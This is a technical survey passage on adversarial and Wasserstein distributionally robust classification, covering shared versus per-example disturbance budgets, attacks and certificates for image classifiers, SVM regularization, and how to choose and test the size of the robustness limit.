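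The training algorithm stores a separate budget for each example and updates it during training, so that susceptible examples receive larger disturbances. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the individual budgets clustered more closely around the overall limit of 0.1 as the order rose from 2 to 7, in line with the theory. But ordinary adversarial training with several attack steps had the lowest error under a pointwise test attack, where it had an advantage because it trains against exactly that kind of attack.

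### Putting a price on movement

A neural network's score is not linear in the features, and the loss can have many local maxima around an example. Finding the worst disturbance is therefore intractable in general, even for one example. A joint budget also requires choosing how much disturbance to allot to each example.

In 2017, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi avoided both difficulties by charging for movement instead of limiting it. For each example x, their method looks for the x′ that maximizes

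loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖².

Each example becomes a separate problem. If the loss is smooth and λ is large compared with the loss's curvature, the expression is concave in x′ and has a single maximum, which gradient steps can find.

The drawback is that the trainer chooses λ rather than ε. Where the loss is nearly linear with slope g, the adversary's best move has length g/(2λ). With λ = 10, the adversary moves an example by 0.15 when the slope is 3, but by only 0.05 once training reduces the slope to 1. Staib and Jegelka note that no closed formula gives the λ that corresponds to a desired ε.

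The penalty is still common in practice, according to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). One of the paper's two methods uses a second neural network as the adversary, and that network's gradient determines where each example moves.

### Attacks that share a budget across images

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, keep the limit ε and approximate the worst case for small values of it. Let g_i be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of item i, which is the fastest rate at which a small disturbance can raise its loss. The worst average loss is then approximately the ordinary average loss plus εΥ, where

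Υ = ((1/m) Σ_i g_i^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For order infinity, Υ is the average of the g_i, and for order 2 it is their root mean square. With w = 1, g_i is 1 at the points −0.5 and −0.4 and 0 at the other three. Υ is therefore 0.4 for order infinity and 0.63 for order 2. Multiplying by ε = 0.2 gives increases of 0.08 and 0.13, which match the losses in the table of orders.

The approximation also gives an attack that moves item i by ε(g_i/Υ)^(q−1) in its most damaging direction. For order infinity, every item moves by ε, as in standard attacks. For order 2, items move in proportion to g_i. The full attack repeats this step many times and scales the disturbances back whenever they exceed the budget.

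An attack on accuracy should not use its budget on images that the network already misclassifies. The usual losses keep rising after an image is misclassified, so attacks that maximize them waste budget on such images. Bai and colleagues therefore use a loss that is zero for misclassified images. They tested it on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The networks classify CIFAR-10, a data set of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes. The table gives average accuracies. A budget of 8/255 allows each color value to change by 8 of its 255 steps. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong pointwise attacks.

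| Measure and budget | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Order 2, cross-entropy loss | Order 2, unmodified margin loss | Order 2, modified margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean length, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

An adversary with an order-2 budget can do everything a pointwise adversary can, so the true accuracy under order 2 cannot be higher than the true accuracy under pointwise attack. The figures of 61.32% and 79.00% therefore reflect weak attacks rather than robust networks.

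Bai and colleagues also estimate a lower bound on accuracy without running an attack. If each new mistake raises an image's loss from the average for correctly classified images to the average for misclassified ones, a limit on the average loss limits the number of new mistakes. For 100 images, their estimates took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack.

However, these estimates are not guarantees, because they assume that few images lie close enough to the boundary for a small disturbance to push them across, and they hold only as the budget approaches zero. At 8/255, the estimated lower bound was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks. The same happens on the five points for order 2 and ε = 0.2, where the formula gives an accuracy of at least 71% but the adversary can reduce it to 59%.

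### Training against a shared budget

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) use the attack to improve networks that already resist pointwise attacks. They start from TRADES, a training method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for predicting differently on an image and its attacked version. They choose the attacked versions under an order-2 budget of 8/255. Choosing them requires Υ, which depends on the whole training set and changes whenever the network does, so they estimate it from a random tenth of the images.

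They took five CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had already trained and trained each for up to 20 more passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues (who introduced TRADES) and Chen and Lee had trained their networks on the original images alone, while Gowal, Cui and Wang and their colleagues had used large additional data sets. The table shows each network's accuracies before and after the extra training, using the best of eight settings for that network.

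| Network | No attack | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

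All five networks became more accurate under the order-2 attack and less accurate without an attack. The first two also improved under pointwise attack. Gowal and colleagues' network gained only 1.15 points under the order-2 attack and lost more than 3 points both without an attack and under pointwise attack. Bai and colleagues used only the original 50,000 images for the extra training, and they suggest that networks built with much larger data sets may need to be trained from scratch with both kinds of attack.

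### Certificates and stronger attacks

An attack gives only a lower bound on how far accuracy can fall, so a guarantee requires an upper bound, called a certificate. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the simplest certificate is the average loss plus Lε, where ε is the limit on the average distance moved and L is the steepest slope of the loss. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, L is ‖w‖∗, the dual norm of the weights, and the certificate is exact.

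For a non-convex loss, the steepest slope times ε can overestimate the rise in the worst average loss. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single data point at 2 and a loss that has slope 1 between 0 and 1 but slope 1/2 beyond. The steepest slope is 1, but the worst average loss rises by only ε/2, because a small mass that moves far outward gains loss at the lower rate.

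Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions. Le and colleagues obtain an upper bound from the steepest of these linear pieces and a lower bound from the steepest direction in which a piece continues forever. The two bounds can coincide, as in their demonstration with two inputs and eight hidden units, but checking every piece of a large network is impractical. The upper bound remains valid for real images, but the lower bound may not, because pixels have limited ranges and an attacker cannot follow a direction forever.

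The paper also gives a lower bound for smooth networks, but this bound cannot be correct in general. It grows in proportion to ε, whereas the loss of a network whose scores level off cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however large the disturbance.

Le and colleagues' attacks split the mass of an image between the original and an altered copy. The stronger version, WDA++, first estimates how far each image must move before the network misclassifies it, then uses the budget on the images that need the smallest changes. The 2023 attack shrinks all disturbances together when they exceed the budget, which wastes budget on images that are hard to change. The next table gives accuracies for five networks, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs.

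| Network and data | No attack | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Order 2, 2023 attack | Order 2, WDA++ | Order 1, WDA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.58% | 27.38% | 15.23% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Wang), CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 52.03% | 36.91% | 23.81% |
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 58.71% | 46.46% | 32.90% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Cui), CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 24.64% | 10.85% | 6.71% |
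| Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.62% | 59.68% | 48.68% | 30.96% | 17.96% |

For the Wang network, WDA++ lowers the order-2 accuracy from about 52% to 37%. The gains from Bai and colleagues' extra training might therefore differ under this attack, but Le and colleagues did not include those retrained networks in their comparison.

Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness. That is true if the goal is protection against a shared budget, but AutoAttack measures accuracy under separate limits, where the same ε allows much less disturbance. Even so, the order-1 results do not depend on extreme changes to most images. For ResNet-18, WDA++ turns 69% of the images from correct to incorrect, so with an average budget of 8/255 over all images, those images can change by at most 11.5/255 on average.

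### Combining both limits in logistic regression

A trainer may expect test-time attacks on every item and also worry that the training data differ from future data. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, cover both with one convex problem. Each item has its own limit α for attacks, and an order-1 ball of radius ε covers the difference in distribution. If labels cannot change and both limits use the same norm, the objective is

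(1/m) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i + α‖w‖∗)) + ε‖w‖∗.

On the five points with w = 1, b = 0, α = 1 and ε = 0.2, the worst-case average loss is 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00. With a finite label cost κ, the problem has one extra constraint per point but is still convex.

Selvi and colleagues then add a second data set from a related source. The true distribution must lie within a given distance of both data sets, which rules out some of the distributions in the first ball. This makes the problem NP-hard even with one point in each data set, so they solve a convex approximation.

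In one experiment, they trained classifiers to distinguish 1 from 7 on 1,000 handwritten digits. The second data set contained 1,000 digits by other writers. The table shows average error rates over 25 repetitions.

| Test attack | Ordinary training | Pointwise limit only | Both limits | Both limits and second data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55% | 1.55% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Sum of changes, 68/255 | 2.17% | 1.84% | 0.66% | 0.57% |
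| Euclidean length, 128/255 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.40% | 2.12% |
| Largest change, 8/255 | 100.00% | 2.60% | 2.20% | 1.95% |

Adding the distributional limit also lowered the error on all ten of their smaller data sets, from 21.54% to 11.76% in the best case and from 10.23% to 9.83% in the worst. But the comparison does not include logistic regression with an ordinary norm penalty, which is equivalent to the distributional limit when κ is infinite, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from allowing for wrong labels and how much from having a penalty at all.

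### What an average limit allows in a deployed system

An average limit lets an attacker change a few inputs completely if most stay as they are. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so no two images differ by more than 1 in any pixel. With an order-1 budget of 8/255, an attacker can therefore replace one image in 32 with any other picture. Under order 2, the same budget allows this for about one image in 1,000. Under order infinity, no pixel in any image can change by more than 8/255.

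Whether a limit on the average is suitable depends on whether harm builds up over many errors or can come from a single one. The operator of a spam filter may mainly care about the share of messages it missorts, and a bound on the average loss limits that share. For a face-recognition lock, one wrong acceptance can be enough to cause harm. An attacker who alters one input in a million can change it beyond recognition while adding at most a millionth of a unit to the average distance. Separate limits on each input protect better in that case, provided that the attacker cannot exceed them. For a system that faces both risks, it makes sense to measure accuracy under each kind of limit, as Bai and colleagues did for their retrained networks.

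## Setting the size of the limit

The robust guarantee holds only if the real disturbance stays within the limit, but a limit far above the real disturbance pushes the weights toward zero. A trainer who knows more about the errors can set the limit more precisely. The procedures below are ordered from those that require a fully known noise distribution to those that require no knowledge of the errors.

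### When the noise distribution is known

A trainer who knows the joint distribution of the disturbances can look for a loss that the classifier will rarely exceed. Let η be the acceptable probability of failure, such as 5%. The chance-constrained problem is to find the w, b and smallest l for which

Pr(Σ_i max(1 − y_i(w·(x_i − δ_i) + b), 0) ≤ l) ≥ 1 − η.

Xu and colleagues call this problem generally intractable and replace it with an easier one. They set c* to the smallest number that the total disturbance stays below with probability 1 − η, and train an SVM with the penalty c*‖w‖∗. Whenever the total is at most c*, the SVM's objective is at least as large as the loss on the correct data, so its minimum is an upper bound on the best possible l.

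A simulation is enough to find c*. It draws one disturbance for every training point, adds up the sizes of the disturbances, and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. For η = 5%, c* is the 9,500th smallest total.

Suppose there are 1,000 points with one feature, and each has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The average absolute error is 0.0798, so the total averages 79.8. Its standard deviation is only 1.9, because large and small errors balance out, so the total stays below c* ≈ 83 with probability 95%. For separate limits to cover all 1,000 errors with probability 95%, each error must stay within its limit with probability 0.95^(1/1000), or 99.995%. This requires ρ = 0.405 for each point, which allows a total of 405.

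The box therefore allows about five times the total disturbance. The factor is 1,000 only when we know nothing except the total. Heavier tails bring the ratio closer to 1,000, as the next table shows for three distributions with the same standard deviation of 0.1.

| Noise | c* | ρ | Total allowed by the box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83 | 0.405 | 405 | 4.9 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 74 | 0.70 | 698 | 9.4 |
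| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 68 | 2.02 | 2,020 | 30 |

Heavier tails make most errors smaller but the largest one much larger. This raises the ratio, because the total depends mainly on the typical error and the box depends on the largest. More features lower the ratio. If each point has 100 features with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.1, every disturbance has a Euclidean length close to 1. Then c* is about 1,001, ρ is about 1.28, and the ratio is only 1.3.

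A shared limit can allow less total disturbance than separate limits do and still give a larger worst-case loss. With one-dimensional normal noise, the shared limit adds 83‖w‖ to the loss on non-separable data. Separate limits add less than that if fewer than 205 of the 1,000 points have scores below 1 + ρ‖w‖.

Both limits allow for more loss than random noise is likely to add for a fixed classifier. If 150 points have scores well below 1 and the rest have scores well above it, the errors at those 150 points partly cancel and, with 95% probability, raise the total loss by no more than about 2‖w‖. The much larger allowance of 83‖w‖ makes the bound hold for all classifiers at once, including one trained on the noisy data.

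The simulation must also reproduce any dependence between errors. If all 1,000 readings share a single normal error with standard deviation 0.1, the 95% limit on the total is 196. Separate limits of 0.196 on each reading allow the same total, so the ratio is 1.

### A prior over the total

Sometimes a trainer has only a rough idea of the total disturbance. Xu and colleagues give the example of a training set that combines several data sets, each with a known amount of disturbance. The trainer can then assign probabilities to different values of the limit c and minimize the average worst-case loss.

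On non-separable data, the worst-case loss under a shared limit is c‖w‖∗ plus the ordinary hinge loss. This is linear in c, so averaging over c replaces it with its mean. If c is 20 with probability 0.9 and 400 with probability 0.1, the trainer should use an SVM with c = 58. Xu and colleagues note that the equivalence with regularization makes this averaging possible, since it is hard to imagine having a prior over the regularization coefficients themselves.

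Replacing an uncertain radius with its mean does not work for separate limits. On the five points with w = 1 and b = 0, the worst-case loss is 2.1 for ρ = 0 and 5.3 for ρ = 1, so the average is 3.7 if both are equally likely. At the mean radius of 0.5, the loss is only 3.4. A larger radius brings more points inside the margin, so the loss rises faster as the radius grows. Under a shared limit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average is 2.6, which equals the worst-case loss at c = 0.5.

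The mean also gives a weaker guarantee than a quantile. In the example with c = 58, the real total exceeds the limit one time in ten, and a trainer who wants 95% confidence needs c = 400.

### Repeated measurements and split samples

If the noise distribution is unknown, measuring some items twice can reveal it. On average, the difference between two independent normal errors is √2 times as large as either error. If the two readings differ by 0.113 on average, the average error is 0.08, which suggests a total limit of about 80 for 1,000 points. Repeating a measurement on the same instrument does not reveal an error that affects both readings equally.

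Without repeated measurements, the trainer can split the data into halves, as Xu and colleagues propose for choosing a norm. The total size of the differences between the halves also suggests a value of c. They do not specify how to pair the points, but a natural choice is to pair points with the same label in the way that minimizes the total distance.

The earlier example with five old and five new points can serve as such a split. The total distance was 1.1, or 0.22 per pair, which suggests c = 2.2 for training on all ten points. This is probably somewhat high, because points in larger samples have closer partners. Other splits would give different totals, so it makes sense to average over many.

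Splitting can set the size of the limit only when there are few features, because with many features even the closest partners are far apart. If two points have 100 independent standard normal features, the distance between them is typically about 14, and even the best partners among a few hundred points are more than 10 apart. When the classes are equally large, the SVM returns w = 0 once the average allowance reaches half the distance between the class means. The means would therefore have to be more than 20 standard deviations apart for this method to produce a useful classifier.

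### Cross-validation

Practitioners usually choose the limit by cross-validation (Gao, 2020, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts. For each candidate limit, they train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeating this so that each part is used once for testing. They then select the limit with the best average result.

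Choosing the limit by validation requires no knowledge of the errors, but the chosen limit has no guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that a radius chosen heuristically does not ensure, with high probability, that the ball contains the true distribution. In the example with five points, every c below 2.7 gives the same classifier, so validation accuracy cannot distinguish c = 0.1 from c = 2, although they are meant to protect against very different disturbances.

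*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) separates these aims in its experiments by recording the radius that cross-validation selects, the radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius for which the worst-case loss exceeds the test loss in at least 95% of trials. Only the last radius is based on how reliably the worst-case loss bounds the test loss.

The held-out points contain the same kinds of errors as the training points. Validation therefore estimates accuracy on future items that are equally noisy, which may be all the trainer needs. It gives little information about accuracy on cleaner items or items an attacker has altered.

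When the size of future attacks is unknown, there may be no single right radius. A larger radius often improves accuracy on heavily disturbed data but reduces it on clean data. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* suggests averaging accuracy over all possible attack sizes and choosing the radius with the best average.

The radius with the best average accuracy depends on how much weight the average gives to attacked data. Suppose one radius gives 95% accuracy on clean data and 60% under attack, while another gives 90% and 80%. The second has the higher average if half of all items are attacked (85% against 77.5%), but the first does if only one in ten is (91.5% against 89%).

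#### Bootstrap and conformal calibration

Two other methods try to estimate how far the sample is from the true distribution. The bootstrap draws new samples from the training data with replacement and measures their Wasserstein distance from the original sample. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026), which is about networks that infer a simulator's parameters, describes this as one alternative to validation. The other is a theoretical formula with explicit constants, which gives a looser bound.

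With many features, the bootstrap is likely to underestimate the distance. A large resample leaves out about 37% of the original points, so only about 37% of the mass has to move. A new sample from the true distribution would share no points with the original, so all of its mass would have to move.

Conformal calibration instead uses past cases in which the required radius is known. To get a 95% guarantee from 99 past cases, the trainer uses the 95th smallest radius. The guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. But the required radius depends on the true distribution, which is usually known only in simulations.

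*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) combines this kind of calibration with a model that predicts the radius from features of the data. In experiments on inventory and investment problems, calibration could make the guarantees more reliable but did not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions.

### Reading the budget from a trained SVM

As derived earlier, an SVM that minimizes ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss implies a shared limit of c = ‖w*‖/C, where w* is its solution. The formula requires the Euclidean norm and a nonzero w*. If the objective omits the ½, as in *Ensemble Methods*, the limit is 2‖w*‖/C. If the software minimizes (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, the shared limit averages λ‖w*‖ per point.

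For the earlier 22 points, the conversion gives:

| C | w | Implied total budget c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 18 |

The first three classifiers are identical but have different budgets, because the weight w = 1 is optimal for every c up to 18. Below C = 1/18, the weight shrinks in proportion to C and the implied budget stays at 18. At c = 18, every weight from 0 to 1 is optimal for the norm penalty, and the squared penalty selects one of them. No value of C gives a budget above 18, the total disturbance that can make the class means coincide.

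The implied budget, ‖w*‖/C, never rises as C increases, so one can train for a chosen budget, such as the 83 from the noise example, by adjusting C. After training with a value of C, one calculates ‖w*‖/C, then lowers C if the result is too small or raises it if the result is too large. The budget is in the units of the features as the SVM receives them, so after standardization it is measured in standard deviations. For a kernel SVM, it limits movement in the kernel's space.

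### Pairing training points with future points

When the limit covers the difference between the training sample and future items, it can shrink as the sample grows. Theorem 8 of Xu and colleagues follows from the pairing argument outlined earlier. They write c for the greatest distance allowed within a pair, which is written ρ here because it limits each point separately.

The bound on the error rate includes γ, the share of test points left without a partner. An unpaired point can have a hinge loss of up to 1 + K‖w‖ + |b|, where K is the largest norm of any feature vector, so the corresponding term in the bound on the average hinge loss is γ(1 + K‖w‖ + |b|).

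If the proof needs T cells of diagonal ρ, counting each label separately, the probability that γ is λ or more is at most

exp(−mλ²/8 + (T + 1) log 2).

Suppose there are two features, each between 0 and 1, and ρ = 0.1. The cells then have sides of 0.071, and covering the space for both labels takes T = 450 cells. To keep γ below 0.05 with 95% probability, the formula requires about a million training points. It counts both the surplus point in one cell and the corresponding missing point in another, and counting each pair once would reduce the requirement to about 250,000. With ten features, T is about 2 × 10^15 and the formula requires about 5 × 10^18 points.

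The paper criticizes separate limits, but this proof uses them. Each pair may differ by up to ρ independently of the others, so the disturbances form a product set with a total of up to mρ. The proof then bounds the worst loss over this set above by mρ‖w‖ plus the total hinge loss. The theorem therefore explains why an SVM can generalize, but does not show that shared limits generalize better. Training with separate limits directly minimizes the worst loss, which is the smaller of the two bounds.

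### Consistency and how slowly the limit may shrink

Theorem 13 concerns kernel SVMs whose limit ρ falls toward zero as the training set grows. If ρ falls slowly enough, and the kernel is smooth enough and can approximate every continuous function, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. This holds with probability one for every distribution on a bounded region.

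As long as ρ stays above zero, the penalty can keep the classifier away from the best one, so ρ must go to zero. But a weaker penalty allows larger weights, which can cause large losses at unpaired points. The average loss is 1 at w = 0 and b = 0, so the trained classifier satisfies ρ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and ‖w‖ can be as large as 1/ρ. Its expected loss from unpaired points is then at most γ(3 + 2K/ρ), where K is now the largest value of k(x, x). For this bound to go to zero, γ must fall faster than ρ.

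Xu and colleagues satisfy both requirements by choosing the smallest ρ that is at least m^(−1/8) and keeps the number of cells T at or below m^(1/8)/log 2 − 1. In the footnote, they then bound the probability that γ/ρ exceeds m^(1/4), but the exponent should be −1/4, since a threshold that grows with m would not make γ/ρ vanish.

This schedule is useful for the proof but far too slow to use in practice. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and the same two features, ρ could not fall to 0.1 until there were about 9 × 10^19 points.

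### Rates for the Wasserstein radius

More recently, researchers have studied how large the average limit ε, the radius of the Wasserstein ball, must be for the worst-case loss to exceed the expected loss on future items. The most direct approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. For m training points with n features, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a radius of order m^(−1/(n+1)), assuming that extreme values are sufficiently rare. With ten features, halving this radius takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data.

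*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the worst-case loss only has to exceed the true loss. Including the true distribution within the limit guarantees this, but is a much stronger requirement. For one fixed classifier, the average loss in a random sample of m points typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√m, regardless of the number of features. A linear classifier with penalty ε‖w‖∗ therefore needs an ε of roughly order 1/√m, plus an allowance for having chosen the classifier after seeing the data.

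Gao credits Blanchet and co-authors with the first radius-selection rule with this rate. Their ball only has to contain some distribution for which the classifier that is best for the true distribution is also optimal. The result holds as the sample grows without limit while the number of features stays fixed.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove a bound for finite samples, but their radius includes a term proportional to n/√m. The bound also requires the size of w to stay above a positive minimum, because the penalty becomes too weak to cover sampling error as w approaches zero. They contrast their explicit bounds with the asymptotic consistency result of Xu and colleagues. The pairing proof also contains an explicit bound for finite samples, but that bound needs too many points to be practical.

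Gao removes the minimum on w by adding a term of order 1/m to the bound. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss and Euclidean distance, the radius is of order 1/√m. Gao describes it as independent of dimension, which is true only if the typical length of the feature vectors stays the same as features are added. Gao's formula contains a constant at least as large as the average squared length, which equals n for n standardized features.

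For 10,000 points with ten independent standard normal features and weights of length at most 10, the formula gives a radius of about 0.43 at 95% confidence, or about 1.16 with 100 such features. For order 2, Gao's radius for linear classifiers grows explicitly with √n.

Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend finite-sample guarantees for linear decision rules to balls of general order and to measures of risk other than average loss. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, cover a wide range of continuous losses, including those of neural networks with ReLU units. Their bound has no extra term, but it requires the data and the model's parameters to lie in bounded sets. The constant also depends on a measure of the model's richness that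 grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters.

That constant can be large. Even if every quantity in Le and Malick's formula equals 1, the radius at 95% confidence is about 293/√m, so a radius of 0.1 requires about 8.6 million points. Above a critical radius, the worst-case loss for some classifiers equals the highest loss possible anywhere in the data region, so the bound is true but uninformative.

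| Basis of the limit | Order of the limit | Effect of more features |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing, Xu and colleagues | m^(−1/n) for a fixed unpaired share | Slows the rate |
| Ball contains the true distribution | m^(−1/(n+1)) | Slows the rate |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, improved bound | 1/√m, up to a logarithm | Raises the constant |
| Gao, linear classifiers, order 1 | 1/√m | None if feature vectors keep the same length |
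| Le and Malick | 1/√m | Raises the constant through the number of parameters |

### Changing the limit as data arrive

An average limit of order 1/√m corresponds to a total budget of order √m. With 100 times as much data, the total budget should be ten times as large and the average a tenth as large. If the trainer keeps C fixed as the sample grows, ‖w*‖ usually settles near a constant, so the total budget ‖w*‖/C also stays about the same and the average falls like 1/m. For the average to fall like 1/√m, C must too.

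Average measurement error does not shrink as the training set grows, because each new reading has its own error. If the trainer wants a bound for future items measured without error, the average limit needs one part for measurement error and another for sampling. The two parts are added together, since each unit of average movement can raise a linear classifier's average hinge loss by at most ‖w‖∗. With an average measurement error of 0.08 and a sampling part of 1/√m for m training points, the average limit is 0.18 for 100 points and 0.09 for 10,000. The corresponding limits on the total disturbance are 18 and 900.

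## Testing the classifier, and what experiments have found

A trained linear classifier needs two tests, neither of which requires a simulated attack. One computes the highest loss that the allowed disturbances can cause, and the other counts the mistakes an adversary could force. Both should use points held out from training, since the min-max bound already covers the training points.

### Counting the errors an adversary can cause

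1. Compute every margin score m_i and count the mistakes on the undisturbed data.
2. Put the scores into the worst-loss formula for each uncertainty set.
3. Divide each positive score by ‖w‖∗. The result is the item's distance from the boundary, in the norm that limits the disturbance.
4. Under separate limits, count the distances that are no greater than ρ. Under a shared limit, sort the distances and add them up, smallest first, until the next one would take the total above c.

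The sorting step is optimal because moving any k items across the boundary takes a total disturbance of at least the sum of the k smallest distances. An item that just reaches the boundary counts as an error.

With w = 1 and b = 0, the four correctly classified points are at distances 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5 from the decision boundary. If the adversary can move every point by up to 2, it can cause three new errors. If the total movement is limited to 2, it can cause only two, because moving the first two points to the boundary uses 1.6 and the remaining 0.4 is not enough for the third. The table adds three other sets.

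| Allowed disturbance | Worst loss | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each point off by up to 2 | 9.8 | 3 |
| Total of at most 2 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Root of the sum of squares at most 2 | 5.36 | 2 |
| At most two points off, each by up to 1 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Each point off by up to 0.4 | 3.1 | 1 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows all allow a total disturbance of 2. Among the three, damage is greatest under the plain shared limit, because the adversary can divide the total according to each point's distance from the boundary. If the adversary can also split a point's mass, as under an average limit, it can use the remaining 0.4 to move a quarter of the point at −1.6 across the boundary, for a total of 2.25 new errors.

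The worst loss also bounds the number of mistakes, but often loosely. For example, a worst loss of 9.8 gives a bound of nine mistakes, although there are only five points and the adversary can cause at most four mistakes in total.

When the test set is larger than the training set, a budget for measurement error should grow with the number of items, while an attacker's fixed budget should stay the same.

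With more than two classes and one linear score s_k per class, an item's distance is the smallest value of (s_k − s_j)/‖w_k − w_j‖∗, where k is its correct class and j runs over the others. For a kernel classifier, counting the errors exactly is usually impractical. Under separate limits, the number of items whose margin score is at most ‖w‖ times the kernel-space radius is an upper bound on the total errors, and the number of errors found by searching for damaging disturbances is a lower bound.

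Decision trees, which sort items by a series of threshold questions about single features, allow an exact count of the errors that a limited total disturbance can cause. For each record, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, check every path that ends in a wrong prediction and find the smallest change that sends the record down one of them. Suppose a tree predicts +1 only if A is at least 3 and B is at least 2. A +1 record with A = 5 and B = 2 is one unit from an error, because lowering B to 1 changes the prediction. The method then sorts the records by the size of the change they need and changes those that need the least first, until it reaches the limit on total disturbance, as with a linear classifier.

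#### Random errors and wrong test labels

Testing against random noise is also worthwhile, though it usually does much less harm than an adversary. If each of the five points has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, about 95% of the errors are below 2 in size. The classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 then makes 1.21 mistakes on average, compared with four in the worst case when every point can be off by 2.

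Wrong labels in the test set distort the results too. If at most Γ labels are wrong, the measured number of mistakes is off by at most Γ. Random label errors move the measured accuracy toward one half. When one label in ten is wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 82%.

### When loss and error count disagree

The classifier with the lower worst-case loss can make more mistakes in the worst case. The table compares two classifiers on the five points, first with a shared limit of 0.5 and then with a separate limit of 0.5 on each point.

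| Classifier | Threshold | Worst loss, shared | Most mistakes, shared | Worst loss, separate | Most mistakes, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 5/7, b = 1/7 | −0.2 | 2.43 | 2 | 3.50 | 2 |
| w = 1.25, b = −0.5 | 0.4 | 2.75 | 1 | 4.00 | 1 |

Both classifiers get the +1 point at −0.5 wrong. The hinge loss grows with the point's distance on the wrong side of the threshold, so training puts the threshold close to that point. This leaves the −1 point at −0.4 only 0.2 from the threshold, and a small disturbance is enough to cause a second mistake. The other classifier leaves the point at −0.5 further on the wrong side and keeps every correctly classified point at least 0.8 from its threshold.

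Random noise can produce another ranking. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the first classifier makes 1.20 mistakes on average and the second makes 1.28. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the second makes fewer mistakes, averaging 1.00 against 1.10 for the first.

The scale of the weights also matters, because two classifiers with the same threshold can make the same number of errors but have very different losses. Choi and colleagues note that convex substitutes for the error count, such as the hinge loss, are known to perform worse than the count itself when data are uncertain or contain outliers.

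If the number of mistakes matters most, a practical compromise is to train with the hinge loss and then choose the b with the lowest worst-case error count on validation data. This takes little computation because b is a single number. Piazza and colleagues also find the weights first, then choose b by solving a second robust problem.

### Signs of failure

A classifier that ignores its input looks perfectly robust. On the five points, w = 0 and b = 1 gives two mistakes, and no disturbance of the features can add another. With a limit of 2 on each point, w = 1 and b = 0 does worse, because it can make four mistakes. The warning sign is an accuracy that equals the share of the largest class and does not fall under any attack. A small w does not prove this failure, because the size of w depends on the units of the features, so one should check whether the predictions vary.

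The penalty and the radius both protect the classifier against disturbances, so using them together can push the weights toward zero even when each seems moderate. One sign of this is that a radius of zero does best in validation whenever the penalty is present. Retraining without the penalty shows how much protection the radius provides by itself.

When features are on different scales, a single limit means very different things for each. Suppose a classifier uses height in meters and weight in kilograms, with coefficients of 20 and 0.2. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the most damaging disturbance changes the height by half a meter and the weight by 5 grams. Printing the worst disturbance in the original units quickly reveals this problem. Rescaling the features by the size of their errors, or using an ellipsoidal limit, fixes it.

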